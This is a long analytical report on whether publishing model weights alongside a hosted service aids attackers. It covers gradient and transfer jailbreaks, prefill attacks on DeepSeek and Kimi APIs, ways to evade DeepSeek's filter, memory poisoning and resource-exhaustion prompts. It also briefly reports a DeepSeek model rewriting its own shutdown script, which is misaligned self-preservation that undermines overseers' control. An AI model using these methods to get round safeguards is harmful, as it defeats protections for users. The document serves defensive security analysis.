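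The closest thing to a field test is *Imprompter* (Fu, Li and colleagues, 2024), which used model weights to search for prompts that trick an AI assistant into misusing its tools. Prompts found this way worked on LeChat, the hosted assistant of Mistral, a French company that also publishes models. The prompts looked like gibberish to a person but made the assistant collect personal details from the user's conversation and send them to the attacker (Cluley, 2024, *AI chatbots can be tricked by hackers into stealing your data*). ChatGLM, a Chinese chatbot, had the same weakness. The details left through an image link, which the chat page would try to load. Mistral fixed the problem by restricting such images (Willison, 2024, *This prompt can make an AI chatbot identify and extract personal details*). This blocked the data's way out without requiring a new model.

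LeChat also shows why someone would attack a hosted model they can download. Someone who only wants harmful text can get it from their own copy, where no one is watching, or from a third-party host. But a copy doesn't contain other users' conversations or connect to their email or files. An attack through another user's session has to work on the hosted service.

The size of frontier models limits the danger for now. Calculating gradients takes more memory than running a model normally, and Tan and colleagues worked mostly on models with 7 to 13 billion parameters. Many attackers lack the hardware to run a gradient search on a model as large as DeepSeek's V4 Pro, so they would have to rent a lot of it or search on a smaller related model.

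### When the hosted model is a later version

Moonshot was in this position for twelve days in autumn 2026, when it hosted Kimi K3.1 Pro but had published only K3, the model K3.1 Pro was trained from. Tan and colleagues' results suggest that many of K3's weaknesses would have carried over to K3.1 Pro. Their attack also worked after further training on human preferences, which developers use to make models more helpful and better behaved. Across the eight families, this training reduced the attack's success rate from 62–83% to 54–76%. On two Llama models with 70 billion parameters, the attack still succeeded 52–64% of the time.

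However, these updates were light, and a commercial update may change a model much more. The training sets held at most 80,000 examples, and the model was usually trained on each example once. For the 70-billion-parameter models, the researchers froze the original weights and trained a small number of new ones.

A new generation of a model is even safer from these attacks. Wang and colleagues' images transferred poorly from Qwen2-VL to its successor, Qwen2.5-VL. So an old model's published weights probably lose their value to an attacker when the developer trains a replacement from scratch, but not each time it improves the existing model. Neither group tested a developer's own hosted update, so we don't know how quickly this happens in practice.

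### When the hosted model is a closed sibling

Alibaba published Qwen4-35B-A3B and kept Qwen4-Max closed, and OpenAI did the same with gpt-oss and its GPT models. Here the evidence points both ways.

Some research suggests that models from the same family share weaknesses. *New Wide-Net-Casting Jailbreak Attacks Risk Large Models* (Xiang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) used open models as stand-ins for hosted relatives such as Alibaba's Qwen-VL-Max, and this worked better than pairing models at random. *Jailbreaking for the Average Jane* (Shukla, Ritik and colleagues, 2026) studied an attacker who picks from a list of known jailbreaks. When the attacker used a 12-billion-parameter model to learn which jailbreaks to pick for a 27-billion-parameter model in the same family, the success rate was only two points lower than when the attacker learned on the larger model itself.

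An exact string of tokens is harder to transfer between models than the choice of a known trick, though. In Tan and colleagues' experiment, GCG prompts from Llama 2 7B and Vicuna worked only 0.6% of the time on variants of Llama 2 13B, the next size up in the same release. This was the lowest success rate in the table.

*Trojan Hippo Bench* (2026) tested a different kind of attack on OpenAI's hosted models, which plants malicious instructions in an AI agent's long-term memory. The researchers tuned the instructions on GPT-5-mini, then used them unchanged on GPT-5. With one type of memory, the success rate fell only from 80% on GPT-5-mini to 70% on GPT-5. With another, it fell from 85% to zero, probably because that type needed more exact formatting. Neither model has public weights, so the test provides some evidence about whether attacks transfer between related models, but none about attacks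 that use gradients computed from published weights.

A large difference in size may help protect the hosted model from attacks developed on the published one. *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes attack images made on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. The images raised the success rate on GPT-5 only from 24% to 26%, and lowered it on Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 30% to 20%. The paper attributes this partly to the hosted models' far greater size, but those models also came from other companies, so the effect of size can't be separated from the effect of a different developer. Qwen4-Max has about 70 times as many parameters as its published counterpart.

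The most informative experiment would be to find jailbreaks on gpt-oss and try them on OpenAI's closed models, then do the same with another company's open model of the same size for comparison. There appears to be no published test like this, so nobody outside OpenAI can say how much the gpt-oss release exposed ChatGPT to jailbreaks.

### What do weights add to ordinary attempts?

An attacker without the weights can still attack a model by trial and error. Two well-known methods, PAIR and TAP, automate this by having a language model write prompts and revise them based on the replies. Tan and colleagues compared both methods with their own attack on five variants of Llama 2 7B.

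| Attacker's access | Method | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Can query the target, no weights | PAIR | 0% |
| Can query the target, no weights | TAP | 3–5% |
| Has the base model's weights, cannot query the target | Probe-Guided Projection | 66–78% |
| Has the base model's weights and can query the target | Probe-Guided Projection | 75–85% |

Attackers who could only query the target almost always failed, while those who also had the base model's weights usually succeeded. Query access improved the odds much less for attackers who already had the weights.

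But Llama 2 is unusually good at refusing. When the researchers attacked the base models directly, PAIR succeeded on 4% of requests to Llama 2 7B and 47% of requests to DeepSeek 7B, while their own method succeeded on 87% and 100%. On DeepSeek 7B, PAIR even did slightly better than GCG, which used the full weights. Attackers gained less from access to the weights when a model was easier to break by conversation.

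Black-box attackers can also do much better than PAIR. Shukla and colleagues used a simple learning procedure that tries 70 known jailbreaks and gradually favours the ones that work. Without using gradients, it succeeded on as many as 97% of harmful requests on average across 15 open models. Against models like these, a gradient search could hardly improve the success rate. The researchers also report a successful small-scale attack on xAI's chatbot, Grok.

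The weights would still help this attacker avoid detection. The learning phase used about 9,000 harmful requests, each followed by a check on whether the answer was useful. A closed service can ban an account long before it sends that many. With a downloaded copy, the attacker can do all the learning in private and already know which jailbreaks to use on the hosted service. Secrecy is therefore one benefit of open weights, and attackers don't need to know anything about gradients to get it.

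Closed developers also face transfer attacks, because attackers can develop prompts on another company's open model. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (2026) reports that in early tests, GCG prompts developed on two open models worked on GPT-3.5 more than 85% of the time and on GPT-4 and Claude 1 more than 45% of the time. Newer hosted models resist such prompts much better, though not uniformly. In *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026), GCG prompts transferred from other models succeeded on a single try 98% of the time on GPT-3.5, 13% on GPT-4o and 1% on Claude Sonnet 4. But *JailBound* (2026), which used a newer attack developed on Qwen2.5-14B, reports success rates of 36% on GPT-4o and 33% on GPT-5.1. The two studies used different attacks and requests, so their figures for GPT-4o are not directly comparable. Together they show that closed developers already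 face a risk well above zero, and the risk of a double release should be compared with that baseline.

An attacker can also make a better stand-in for a closed model through distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. Angell and colleagues did this with two open models, using answers to 52,000 harmless instructions. The training made the first model more similar to the second, and jailbreaks developed on the first then worked better on the second. In the pair that changed most, the similarity score rose from 0.28 to 0.42. The training required no harmful requests to the second model, so a developer that watches only for such requests would not detect it. Although the targets were open models, the method needs only black-box access, so an attacker could try it on a closed one. Published weights spare attackers the queries and training, and provide a closer match than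 distillation is likely to achieve.

Published weights should therefore help attackers most against a hosted model that resists known jailbreaks and whose developer bans persistent attackers. This is an inference from small models, because no published experiment compares attackers with and without the weights against a strongly defended commercial service. It also applies only to safeguards trained into the model. The weights contain no information about a separate filter layer, such as DeepSeek's risk control system, so an attacker has to test prompts against it on the live service, using an account whose activity the developer logs. Angell and colleagues recommend classifiers outside the model partly because a developer can upgrade them without changing the model.

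## What protects the hosted model that the downloaded model lacks?

The developer of a hosted model can put a filter around it, ban abusers, repair weaknesses and replace the model. A downloaded model has only the refusals it learned in training. In DeepSeek's own tests, R1 gave unsafe answers to 86% of jailbreak attempts without the company's filter and to 4% with it. But hosting helps only if the developer provides effective protection. When outside researchers attacked a later DeepSeek model through the official API, three simple jailbreaks worked almost every time.

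### How DeepSeek's filter works

DeepSeek described its risk control system in a safety report attached to its paper *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). After each conversation turn, the system checks the user's message against a list of keywords that often appear in unsafe requests. If the message contains one, the system sends the message and R1's answer to another DeepSeek model, V3, with a fixed set of instructions.

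The instructions tell V3 to act as a content safety manager and check the answer against eleven standards, which cover matters such as illegal activity, private information, medical and financial advice, and local law. V3 writes a short analysis, then lists the standards the answer breaks or returns −1 if it breaks none. The system uses this verdict to decide whether to retract the answer.

V3 has an easier task than R1 because it reads R1's finished answer, where any harmful content is already visible. V3's instructions also warn that the user may have manipulated R1 through role-play or leading questions.

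The keyword list saves computation, because V3 has to process only some of the conversations. But the system retracts an answer only if a keyword matches and V3 also flags a problem, so an attacker has to evade only one of the two checks.

A hosted service can also retract an answer too late to stop the user from getting it. For *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services* (2026), Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues put 80 politically sensitive questions to five Chinese chat services in March 2025, in English and two forms of written Chinese, and decrypted the traffic reaching their own browser. DeepSeek's web app sometimes blocked a question before the model started to answer, and sometimes let the model write an answer, then replaced it with a notice. By then, the browser had typically received almost the whole answer, so anyone recording the traffic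 could keep it.

That study was about political censorship, and DeepSeek may handle dangerous requests differently. The safety report describes only a check after the answer, so the early blocks probably came from at least one other filter in the app. But if DeepSeek retracts dangerous answers in the same way, a prepared attacker would have received complete answers to some of the requests that DeepSeek's tests counted as refusals.

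### What the filter achieved in DeepSeek's tests

DeepSeek's staff wrote 20 questions in Chinese on each of 28 risky subjects and translated them into English, for a total of 1,120 questions. For the jailbreak test, they randomly combined these questions with 2,232 jailbreak templates they had collected. OpenAI's GPT-4o then sorted the answers into three groups. An answer counted as safe if it responded to the question and warned about the risks, and unsafe if it broke ethical or safety standards. The third group was refusals, including those produced by the filter. In a sample, GPT-4o's judgements agreed with people's more than 95% of the time.

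The table converts DeepSeek's percentages into results per 1,000 requests. The safe answers are what remains after subtracting the other two groups.

| Test | Unsafe answers | Refusals | Safe answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain questions, R1 alone | 252 | 56 | 692 |
| Plain questions, R1 with filter | 85 | 273 | 642 |
| Jailbreaks, R1 alone | 859 | 19 | 122 |
| Jailbreaks, R1 with filter | 43 | 873 | 84 |
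| Jailbreaks, V3 alone | 364 | 89 | 547 |
| Jailbreaks, V3 with filter | 23 | 465 | 512 |

On plain questions, the filter added 217 refusals, 167 of which replaced unsafe answers. The other 50, nearly a quarter, replaced answers that were safe by DeepSeek's own standard.

The filter blocked safe answers most often for questions about crime, at 82 per 1,000 requests, compared with 25 to 35 in the other three categories. It was least successful with "harmful behaviour", which includes self-harm, threats and breaches of privacy. In that category, 130 answers per 1,000 were still unsafe, possibly because people can ask about these things in everyday words, which a keyword list can't include without flagging many harmless conversations.

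These figures don't show how often the filter affects ordinary users, because every question in the set was about a risky subject. DeepSeek also used a public test, XSTest, which includes harmless questions that sound dangerous, but it didn't publish separate XSTest scores with and without the filter.

R1 with the filter refused 873 of 1,000 jailbreak requests. These refusals matter less than those on plain questions, since few people paste a jailbreak into a chatbot for innocent reasons, and the filter blocked only 38 safe answers. R1 with the filter even gave fewer unsafe answers to jailbreaks than to plain questions. DeepSeek doesn't explain why, but the jailbreak templates may have contained keywords the filter looks for, or produced answers so obviously harmful that V3 rarely missed them.

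The filter worked better with a model that was already safer. Behind the same filter, V3 gave 512 safe answers to jailbreak attempts and R1 gave 84. The filter can only remove bad answers, so a developer that relies on it to make up for weak training ends up with a service that refuses almost everything suspicious.

R1's weakness under attack isn't typical of open models, either. Without a filter, V3 gave unsafe answers to 36% of jailbreaks, compared with 30% for GPT-4o and 26% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The GPT-4o and Claude figures include the effect of any filters their developers were running.

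*DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) rates R1's safety without the filter as moderate and comparable to GPT-4o's. That is fair for plain questions, where R1 gave unsafe answers 25% of the time and GPT-4o 22%. But under jailbreaks R1 failed almost three times as often as GPT-4o, so the rating is a poor guide to how a downloaded copy behaves when someone attacks it.

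Some of R1's unsafe output was in its written reasoning. On HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests, R1 alone scored 35% for safety. The score rose to 58% when the reasoning was hidden, and to 96% when DeepSeek also applied the filter. A hosted service can screen or hide the reasoning, but anyone running the weights can read all of it. DeepSeek attributes much of the low score to copyright, since R1 readily wrote out song lyrics, so the low score overstates how often the model gave dangerous help.

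DeepSeek also translated its questions into 50 languages. The filter raised R1's safety score on the translated questions from 74% to 86%, close to Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 88%. But a safe answer earned five points, a refusal four and an unsafe answer none, so a filter would raise the score even if it blocked three safe answers for every unsafe one.

### How far to trust the 4%

DeepSeek tested its own product, and a real attacker would test the filter harder. The templates were fixed, so nobody reworded a request after it failed. DeepSeek also attached each template to the original question, so the filter could probably still match any keywords in the question.

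An average over random templates also understates what a persistent attacker can do. If each attempt had an independent 4.3% chance of success, someone who tried 20 templates on one question would have about a 58% chance of getting at least one unsafe answer. The real chance is probably lower, because attempts fail more often on some questions than on others. An attacker who succeeded would also leave up to 19 failed attempts in the account's records.

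The second check in DeepSeek's filter is unusually easy to study because DeepSeek's paper prints the full review instructions and the weights of V3, the reviewing model, are public. An attacker with enough hardware can rebuild the check and test privately which answers it accepts. They could also use V3's weights to compute a transfer attack against the reviewer. The keyword list is secret, but passing either check is enough, so an attacker who can reliably fool V3 doesn't need to know the keywords. DeepSeek may have changed the instructions or the reviewing model since the paper was published.

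A developer can open its main model and still avoid this weakness by using an unpublished model as the reviewer or by not publishing the instructions.

### The attack on V4-Pro through the official API

In May 2026, FAR.AI, an AI safety research nonprofit, published a very different result. In *Security Stress Test*, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) used DeepSeek's official API, not a downloaded copy, to ask DeepSeek-V4-Pro for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism. The model refused every direct request. The researchers then tried three jailbreaks.

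| Attack | What the attacker wrote | Time needed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public jailbreak made for V3.2, which imitates a test mode | User's message | 15 minutes | 100% |
| False claim of special authority | User's message and standing instructions | 45 minutes | 99.6% |
| False safety approval at the start of the answer | User's message, standing instructions and start of the answer | 150 minutes | 99.6% |

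The success rate was at least 98% in every subject area. The jailbroken model also kept nearly all of its ability in biology, chemistry and coding, so it could still give useful help.

The third attack relied on a feature of DeepSeek's API. According to the service's reference guide, *Chat Completions API*, a customer can supply text that the model's answer must begin with. This has ordinary uses, such as continuing half-written code, but it also lets an attacker write the compliant opening directly, without searching through the weights.

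*A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, 2026) reports the same weakness in Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot both hosts and offers for download. The model complied with 0.3% of direct harmful requests, but with up to 99.4% when the researchers wrote the opening of its answer.

### Why did the two tests disagree?

DeepSeek reported that 4% of jailbreaks got past its filter, but FAR.AI found that nearly all did. One possible reason is that the API lacks the filter DeepSeek described or has a weaker one.

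DeepSeek's public documents don't make clear whether its risk control system covers the API as well as the app. The safety report says the system runs in DeepSeek's "official services", without distinguishing the two. The API guide lists a content filter among the reasons an answer may stop, so the API can block some output, but the guide doesn't say what triggers the filter. It also invites business customers to label their own users with an ID, partly to help DeepSeek deal with unsafe content.

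DeepSeek's API terms give it a reason to filter the API less. The terms (DeepSeek, 2025) describe the API as a "neutral, basic" technology service and make the customer responsible for managing its own users and preventing misuse. A company that builds a medical or security product on the API may need answers that a public chatbot should withhold, and it can add a filter suited to its purpose, but an attacker who opens an API account has no intention of adding one.

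DeepSeek's December 2026 risk policy, however, treats the website and the API as one controlled channel, separate from the weights (Liu, 2026, *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*). This implies that the API has guardrails too, though they may not be the same as the app's or as those in place in May.

Some recent evidence also suggests that a provider's filters affect how DeepSeek models behave. ChinaTechNews reports that the safety organisation Concordia AI tested whether a DeepSeek model would try to rewrite its own shutdown script. It did so in 40% of tests without the provider's guardrails and in 12% with them. But the tests measured the model's behaviour as an agent, not its resistance to jailbreaks.

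FAR.AI's results look like those of a model with no effective filter. Its researchers asked about weapons and terrorism, the subjects a keyword list is most likely to cover, and the model gave detailed, harmful answers that a reviewer like V3 should have recognised. The most likely explanation is that the system described in 2025 was not protecting the API in the same form in May 2026.

The attacks also differed. DeepSeek averaged over thousands of random combinations, many of them probably poor, while FAR.AI's researchers picked or wrote three attacks with a good chance of working, as an attacker would. Even if the filter worked as DeepSeek described, a few well-chosen jailbreaks could have succeeded much more than 4% of the time.

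The models also differed, but this probably explains less. V4-Pro refused every direct request, while R1 without its filter often gave unsafe answers to plain questions. However, FAR.AI's requests may have been more obviously harmful than DeepSeek's. DeepSeek's tests suggest that most of R1's protection against jailbreaks came from the filter, so a change in the model alone shouldn't have raised the jailbreak success rate to nearly 100%.

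Sending the same jailbreaks to the app, the API and a downloaded copy would show how much protection each has, but no one appears to have published such a test. The public jailbreak would be a good choice because it needs only the user's message, so it could be entered unchanged in the app's text box.

### Closed models vary just as much

Keeping the weights private doesn't guarantee a good filter. In July 2026, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (*AI Security Leaderboard*) tested four closed models with 1,000 randomly assembled jailbreaks and 500 designed with expert guidance. They called a jailbreak universal if it worked on more than 75% of the harmful requests in at least one subject area.

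| Hosted model | Universal jailbreaks, random | Universal jailbreaks, expert-guided | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |

FAR.AI's summary, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), credits the best results to more than a year of investment in layered defences, including refusal training, filters on both questions and answers, and monitors that read the model's reasoning. The full study recommends making the input and output filters independent, so that one can catch what the other misses. DeepSeek's 2025 design is weaker because V3 reads only the conversations that the keyword list flags.

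The tests left out attacks that adapt to the target's replies or use its weights, so a score of zero doesn't mean that a model is secure. In these tests, V4-Pro's hosted version was about as easy to break as the worst closed models. Developers can put strong filters around a hosted model whether or not they have published its weights.

### Repairing a hosted model and a downloaded one

When a jailbreak becomes public, a hosted service's staff can add keywords or change the reviewer's instructions. These changes could take effect within hours because neither requires training a model. Staff can also switch off a feature that attackers are abusing, such as the option to write the start of the model's answer. DeepSeek's terms allow it to suspend an account without notice and report suspected crimes to the authorities.

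The developer can also replace the hosted model. DeepSeek's API guide lists only two model names, neither with a version date, so DeepSeek can move every customer to an improved model without changing the name. Fangcun AI, a Chinese safety group, tested V4.1 Flash through the public API in October 2026 and found it safer than earlier V4 models in several respects, including blackmail scenarios and access to dangerous tools, according to AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026). The tests covered the model's behaviour as an agent, and it often seemed to recognise that it was being tested, so it may behave differently in normal use.

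With downloaded weights, the developer can only publish a corrected version and hope people switch to it. Someone who wants to exploit a flaw can keep the old files forever. In discussing V4-Pro, Struppek and colleagues argue that once a jailbreak for an open model is public, unskilled people can use it indefinitely.

They are right about the copies, but in their experiment the old jailbreak worked on DeepSeek's own API, where DeepSeek could have blocked it even though the weights were public. The jailbreak had been circulating on social media since V3.2, so DeepSeek had the chance to add a filter rule for it and to train V4-Pro to resist it. It evidently did neither effectively. Other providers do patch well-known jailbreaks, which is why Timm and colleagues rewrote the public prompts in their collection.

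Unlike the images tuned to one Qwen generation, this ordinary-language jailbreak transferred unchanged to a new major version of DeepSeek's model, so a developer can't count on a new model to make old jailbreaks obsolete.

An unpatched jailbreak may matter little to a skilled attacker with a downloaded copy. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that further training can weaken a public model's safeguards, and an attacker who removes the refusals no longer needs a jailbreak. But retraining a model of V4-Pro's size takes expertise and expensive hardware. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) ran its own copy of V4-Pro on rented data-centre chips to measure its abilities, which few individuals could afford. A person without those resources would more likely paste a public jailbreak into a third-party host that runs the model without a filter, so a permanent flaw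 is valuable to them.

Open weights could also weaken a developer's reasons to patch its own service. If DeepSeek blocks a jailbreak on its API, someone seeking harmful text can use the same jailbreak on another copy of the model, so the patch prevents less harm than it would for a closed model. There is no direct evidence that DeepSeek reasoned this way. Developers of closed models also leave known kinds of attack unblocked, as shown by how little it takes to break Grok and Gemini. The argument doesn't apply to attacks on other users' conversations or connected accounts.

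DeepSeek can repair its hosted service by changing its private filter, and attackers can't examine that change by downloading the model. If DeepSeek instead retrains the model and publishes the new weights, as it did with the revised V4 Pro in August 2026, attackers can test new jailbreaks on the repaired model using their own hardware.

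## Does publication help attackers overload the servers or spy on users?

An attacker doesn't need to get past a hosted model's safeguards to overload it, because anyone can send a hard maths problem that can keep a reasoning model writing for a quarter of an hour. The weights help an attacker search for prompts that keep the model running even longer, but in published tests people without the weights found effective prompts for a few cents. Attackers don't need the weights to spy on users through timing or traffic sizes either. Publication helps attackers more when they need to practise on a realistic copy of the service, for instance to exploit a flaw in its serving software.

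### Why one request can cost so much

A model keeps writing until it picks a special end token or reaches a length limit that the service has set. The amount of reasoning depends heavily on the question, so users control much of what a request costs. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ReasoningBomb*, approximate the cost as

C ≈ κ(L_in + L_rp + L_out)

where the three lengths count the tokens in the prompt, the reasoning and the final answer, and κ is the average cost of a token. This understates the cost of very long answers. To produce each new token, the chips have to read stored results for all the earlier ones, so later tokens take more work than early ones. The stored results also fill memory that other users' requests need.

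A resource-exhaustion prompt is designed to make the model do as much computation as possible. API customers pay for every token, including reasoning tokens, but the provider bears the cost when the prompt comes from a free account or a flat subscription.

### What the weights add to the search

Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *An Engorgio Prompt Makes Large Language Model Babble on*, used full access to a model to find prompts that make its output longer. They added up the probabilities that the model would stop at each position in the text, then used gradients to change the prompt and lower that total. The resulting prompts were 32 tokens long, mostly incoherent, and made the output roughly 2 to 13 times longer across 13 open models with up to 30 billion parameters. On Samantha, a chat model with 7 billion parameters and a limit of 4,096 tokens, the average output rose from 314 tokens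 to 3,952.

The effect was fragile, though. When the researchers raised the temperature, which controls how randomly the software picks tokens, from 0.1 to 0.7, Samantha's average output fell from 944 tokens to 406, out of a maximum of 1,024.

Dong and colleagues argue that the services at risk are those running open models. Attackers can download the model and prepare their prompts in private, and many of these services limit the number of requests but not the tokens in each. The researchers left OpenAI's closed models out of their main threat model because attackers don't have the weights. If they are right, a developer that publishes a model's weights while also hosting the model puts its own free chat service at risk.

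Later tests on reasoning models give less support to the argument. In *Excessive Reasoning Attack on Reasoning LLMs*, Si, Li and colleagues (2025) ran a gradient search on two small models that DeepSeek had distilled from R1, and found ten-token additions to maths questions that made the reasoning three to nine times longer. They then tried these additions on the full R1, hosted by Baidu. Those from one small model lengthened the average answer by 260 tokens, to 1,528, and those from the other shortened it by 87. The first set had a larger effect on OpenAI's closed o1-mini, adding 647 tokens. The small published models were therefore no more useful for developing an attack on R1 than for developing one on a competitor's closed model.

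Liu and colleagues used the weights differently, to speed up the search for prompts. Trial and error is slow because the attacker has to wait for each answer, and the best prompts produce the longest answers. On the researchers' own server, seven increasingly strong prompts took between 23 and 191 seconds each. They trained a small predictor to estimate the length of a model's reasoning from its internal activations as it read the prompt. Each estimate took about a fifth of a millisecond. They then used the predictor to train another model to write short, natural-sounding puzzles.

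The predictor used the activations of an open 32-billion-parameter model distilled from R1. Its estimates had a correlation of 0.56 with the true lengths on prompts it hadn't seen, and the same correlation for Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, a model it hadn't been trained on. An attacker using this method therefore needs the weights of some open reasoning model, not those of the target.

The table shows the average number of tokens that four models generated in response to different prompts. The last column shows the attack version with the highest average across all ten models tested.

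| Model | Simple factual questions | Competition maths problems | Puzzles from an untrained language model | Puzzles from the trained attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 (open) | 791 | 18,136 | 15,721 | 21,538 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (closed) | 401 | 9,591 | 20,465 | 24,701 |
| GPT-5 (closed) | 1,232 | 2,222 | 6,400 | 6,783 |
| Gemini 3 (closed) | 781 | 11,534 | 15,949 | 21,646 |

The trained attack made R1 produce only 19% more tokens than maths problems from a school competition did. On the closed models, it led to many more tokens than the maths problems, but so did puzzles that a language model wrote without any special training. Someone without the weights or any technical skill could get most of the effect.

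Liu and colleagues also tried Dong and colleagues' prompts on these models and found them useless. R1 wrote 322 to 447 tokens in response, fewer than for a simple factual question. This tested whether the prompts transfer to other models, so it doesn't show how well a gradient search on R1's own weights would work. Researchers have yet to publish such a search on the full weights of a frontier model, though that experiment would best measure the risk of a double release.

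Publishing the weights might not help attackers overload the servers much, because they can already search cheaply for prompts that cause long replies. *ThinkTrap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) judged each prompt only by the length of the hosted model's reply. It took about 10,000 tokens of queries, which cost roughly two cents, to find a prompt that made R1 write more than 4,096 tokens. That threshold is low, since R1 writes four times as much when it solves a competition problem, but the prompts were only 20 tokens long. The method also worked on closed models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro.

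Li and colleagues found a way a developer's open models could help attackers. Prompts they developed on a small R1-distilled model often worked on R1 and its other distilled versions, but rarely on unrelated models. These prompts transferred better than Si and colleagues' did, perhaps because they replaced the whole question rather than only adding to it. But practising on the small model saves an attacker only a few cents per prompt.

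Another kind of attack raises costs for a company that builds a product with the model. In *OverThink* (2025), researchers hid puzzles in material that an application would read, such as a web page. The model worked on the puzzle as well as the user's question, then gave the expected answer, so the user had little reason to suspect anything. The puzzles made the model's reasoning up to 46 times longer. Puzzles developed on R1 also worked on OpenAI's closed o1, and vice versa, so the attack didn't require access to the target's weights.

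### What would it take to add 10% to DeepSeek's load?

DeepSeek has published enough about its service for an outsider to estimate the size of a serious attack. Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism* reproduces DeepSeek's overview of the system that runs V3 and R1, which gives figures for the 24 hours from noon on 27 February 2025. The two models generated 168 billion tokens in that time, at 20 to 22 tokens a second for each user. DeepSeek used an average of 226.75 nodes, each with eight Nvidia H800 chips.

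DeepSeek's 168 billion tokens a day work out to about 1.94 million a second. At 21 tokens a second per answer, DeepSeek was writing roughly 93,000 answers at any moment. To raise that number by 10%, an attacker would have to keep about 9,300 more answers running at all times.

Those answers would total about 700 million tokens an hour. The attacker would pay about $1,530 for them at R1's API price of $2.19 per million output tokens, but would pay DeepSeek nothing if they used the free chat service.

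DeepSeek might make money from a paying attacker. A node writing answers averaged about 14,800 tokens a second, so the extra work would occupy around 13 nodes. DeepSeek valued each chip at $2 an hour, so the work would cost it about $210, a seventh of what the attacker would pay. The true cost would be higher, because very long answers take more work per token. But an attacker who wants to cost DeepSeek money would use the free service.

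An attacker who wants to slow the service down would need to know how much spare capacity it has, and these figures measure only average use. DeepSeek used up to 278 nodes at the busiest time of day. At night, it moved some of them to research and training, so it could have absorbed a 10% increase by moving a few back. It is unclear whether it could have absorbed the same increase during the day, because it had only just resumed selling API credit after its server shortage.

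The example also shows how resource-exhaustion prompts reduce the number of requests an attacker has to send. At this speed, R1 takes about 38 seconds to answer a simple factual question, so the attacker would need to send about 14,800 such questions a minute to keep 9,300 answers going. Liu and colleagues' puzzles would each take about 17 minutes to answer, so 540 requests a minute would be enough. Competition maths problems would require about 650 a minute.

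A limit of ten requests a minute per account would therefore barely hinder the attack, since 55 accounts could send all the puzzles. But if the service generated only one answer at a time for each account, the attacker would need 9,300 accounts. Sign-up checks would then matter a great deal, because they determine how much those accounts cost. A daily token limit per account would also force the attacker to open more accounts.

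DeepSeek's figures make this arithmetic possible, but an attacker can do without it. They could simply add requests until the service slowed down.

### Do long answers slow down other users?

The damage to other users depends on how the serving software shares the chips among requests. Liu and colleagues simulated a server that handled one request at a time, in order of arrival. When 10% of the requests were attacks and answers could run to 32,000 tokens, the attacks took 64.3% of the computing time and halved the number of ordinary requests served. With a limit of 4,000 tokens, the attacks took 27.4%.

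Most real services use continuous batching, which lets a new request into the batch as soon as any other finishes, so a short request doesn't have to wait for a long one. Wang, Fan and colleagues (2026) tested this with vLLM in *Rethinking Latency Denial-of-Service*. Even when 50–75% of requests were attacks, ordinary users waited only 3–5.7% longer for the first token of an answer, and each later token took about 7% longer.

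Wang and colleagues then found a weakness in vLLM's default settings. Every unfinished answer takes up memory. When the memory is full, a request that doesn't fit delays all the requests behind it, and vLLM may interrupt answers in progress and later redo some of the work. Their attack timed its requests to keep the memory full, which increased the average wait for a first token from 0.15 to 11 seconds on one small model and from 0.13 to 98 seconds on another. Each attack cost less than a dollar at typical API prices.

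Openness makes this attack easier. The attacker can't see how full the memory is, but can estimate it from small changes in how quickly tokens arrive. Wang and colleagues trained their estimator on their own matching system, which anyone can set up if the developer has published the weights, the serving software and the type of chip it uses. The attacker also needs to know how the software queues and interrupts requests, which they can read in its code. If the model or software is secret, the attacker has to guess.

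But the attack may not work on a large service. In the main tests, the whole model ran on a single graphics chip. When the researchers spread a model over more chips, filling the memory became much harder, and with eight chips the attack largely failed. A developer with hundreds of nodes can also send new requests to less busy ones.

The most dramatic results in this field come from small or old equipment. Li and colleagues report that their prompts cut a server's output to as little as 1% of normal and sometimes crashed it. One of these tests used a machine with four consumer graphics cards and a general-purpose software library. The researchers did not stress-test a commercial service, which would have been unethical.

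These prompts are hard to detect because a good one is a hard question. Liu and colleagues combined a filter for unnatural text with a language model used to spot deliberate time-wasting. The combination caught all of Dong and colleagues' gibberish but at most 1.6% of the new puzzles, and it flagged 1.1% of genuine maths problems. Dong and colleagues consider a filter for unnatural text impractical even against gibberish, because real users write so unevenly that it would block too many of them. Liu and colleagues' filter raised no false alarms, but they tested it on neatly written exam and quiz questions. *Chatter Attack* (2026) made a small R1 model's answers up to 31.5 times longer, and none of the several defences it tested fully removed the effect.

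Limits on computation are more reliable. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (2026), a survey, recommends that the service cap the computation each request can use, whether or not anyone recognises the request as an attack. A hard limit on length is the simplest version, but it cuts off honest users with difficult problems.

Li and colleagues tested a gentler method, in which the server generates a fixed number of tokens for a request, such as 1,024, before moving it to the back of the queue. This kept the service running under an attack from one user, though long legitimate answers took longer. It would work less well against an attack from many accounts at once. Wang and colleagues suggest limiting the total memory each customer can use across all their accounts. None of these defences depends on keeping the weights secret.

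### Can a stranger tell what someone else has asked?

DeepSeek reported that 56.3% of its 608 billion input tokens in one day came from its cache. If customers share a cache, a fast reply to one of them can reveal that another recently sent the same text.

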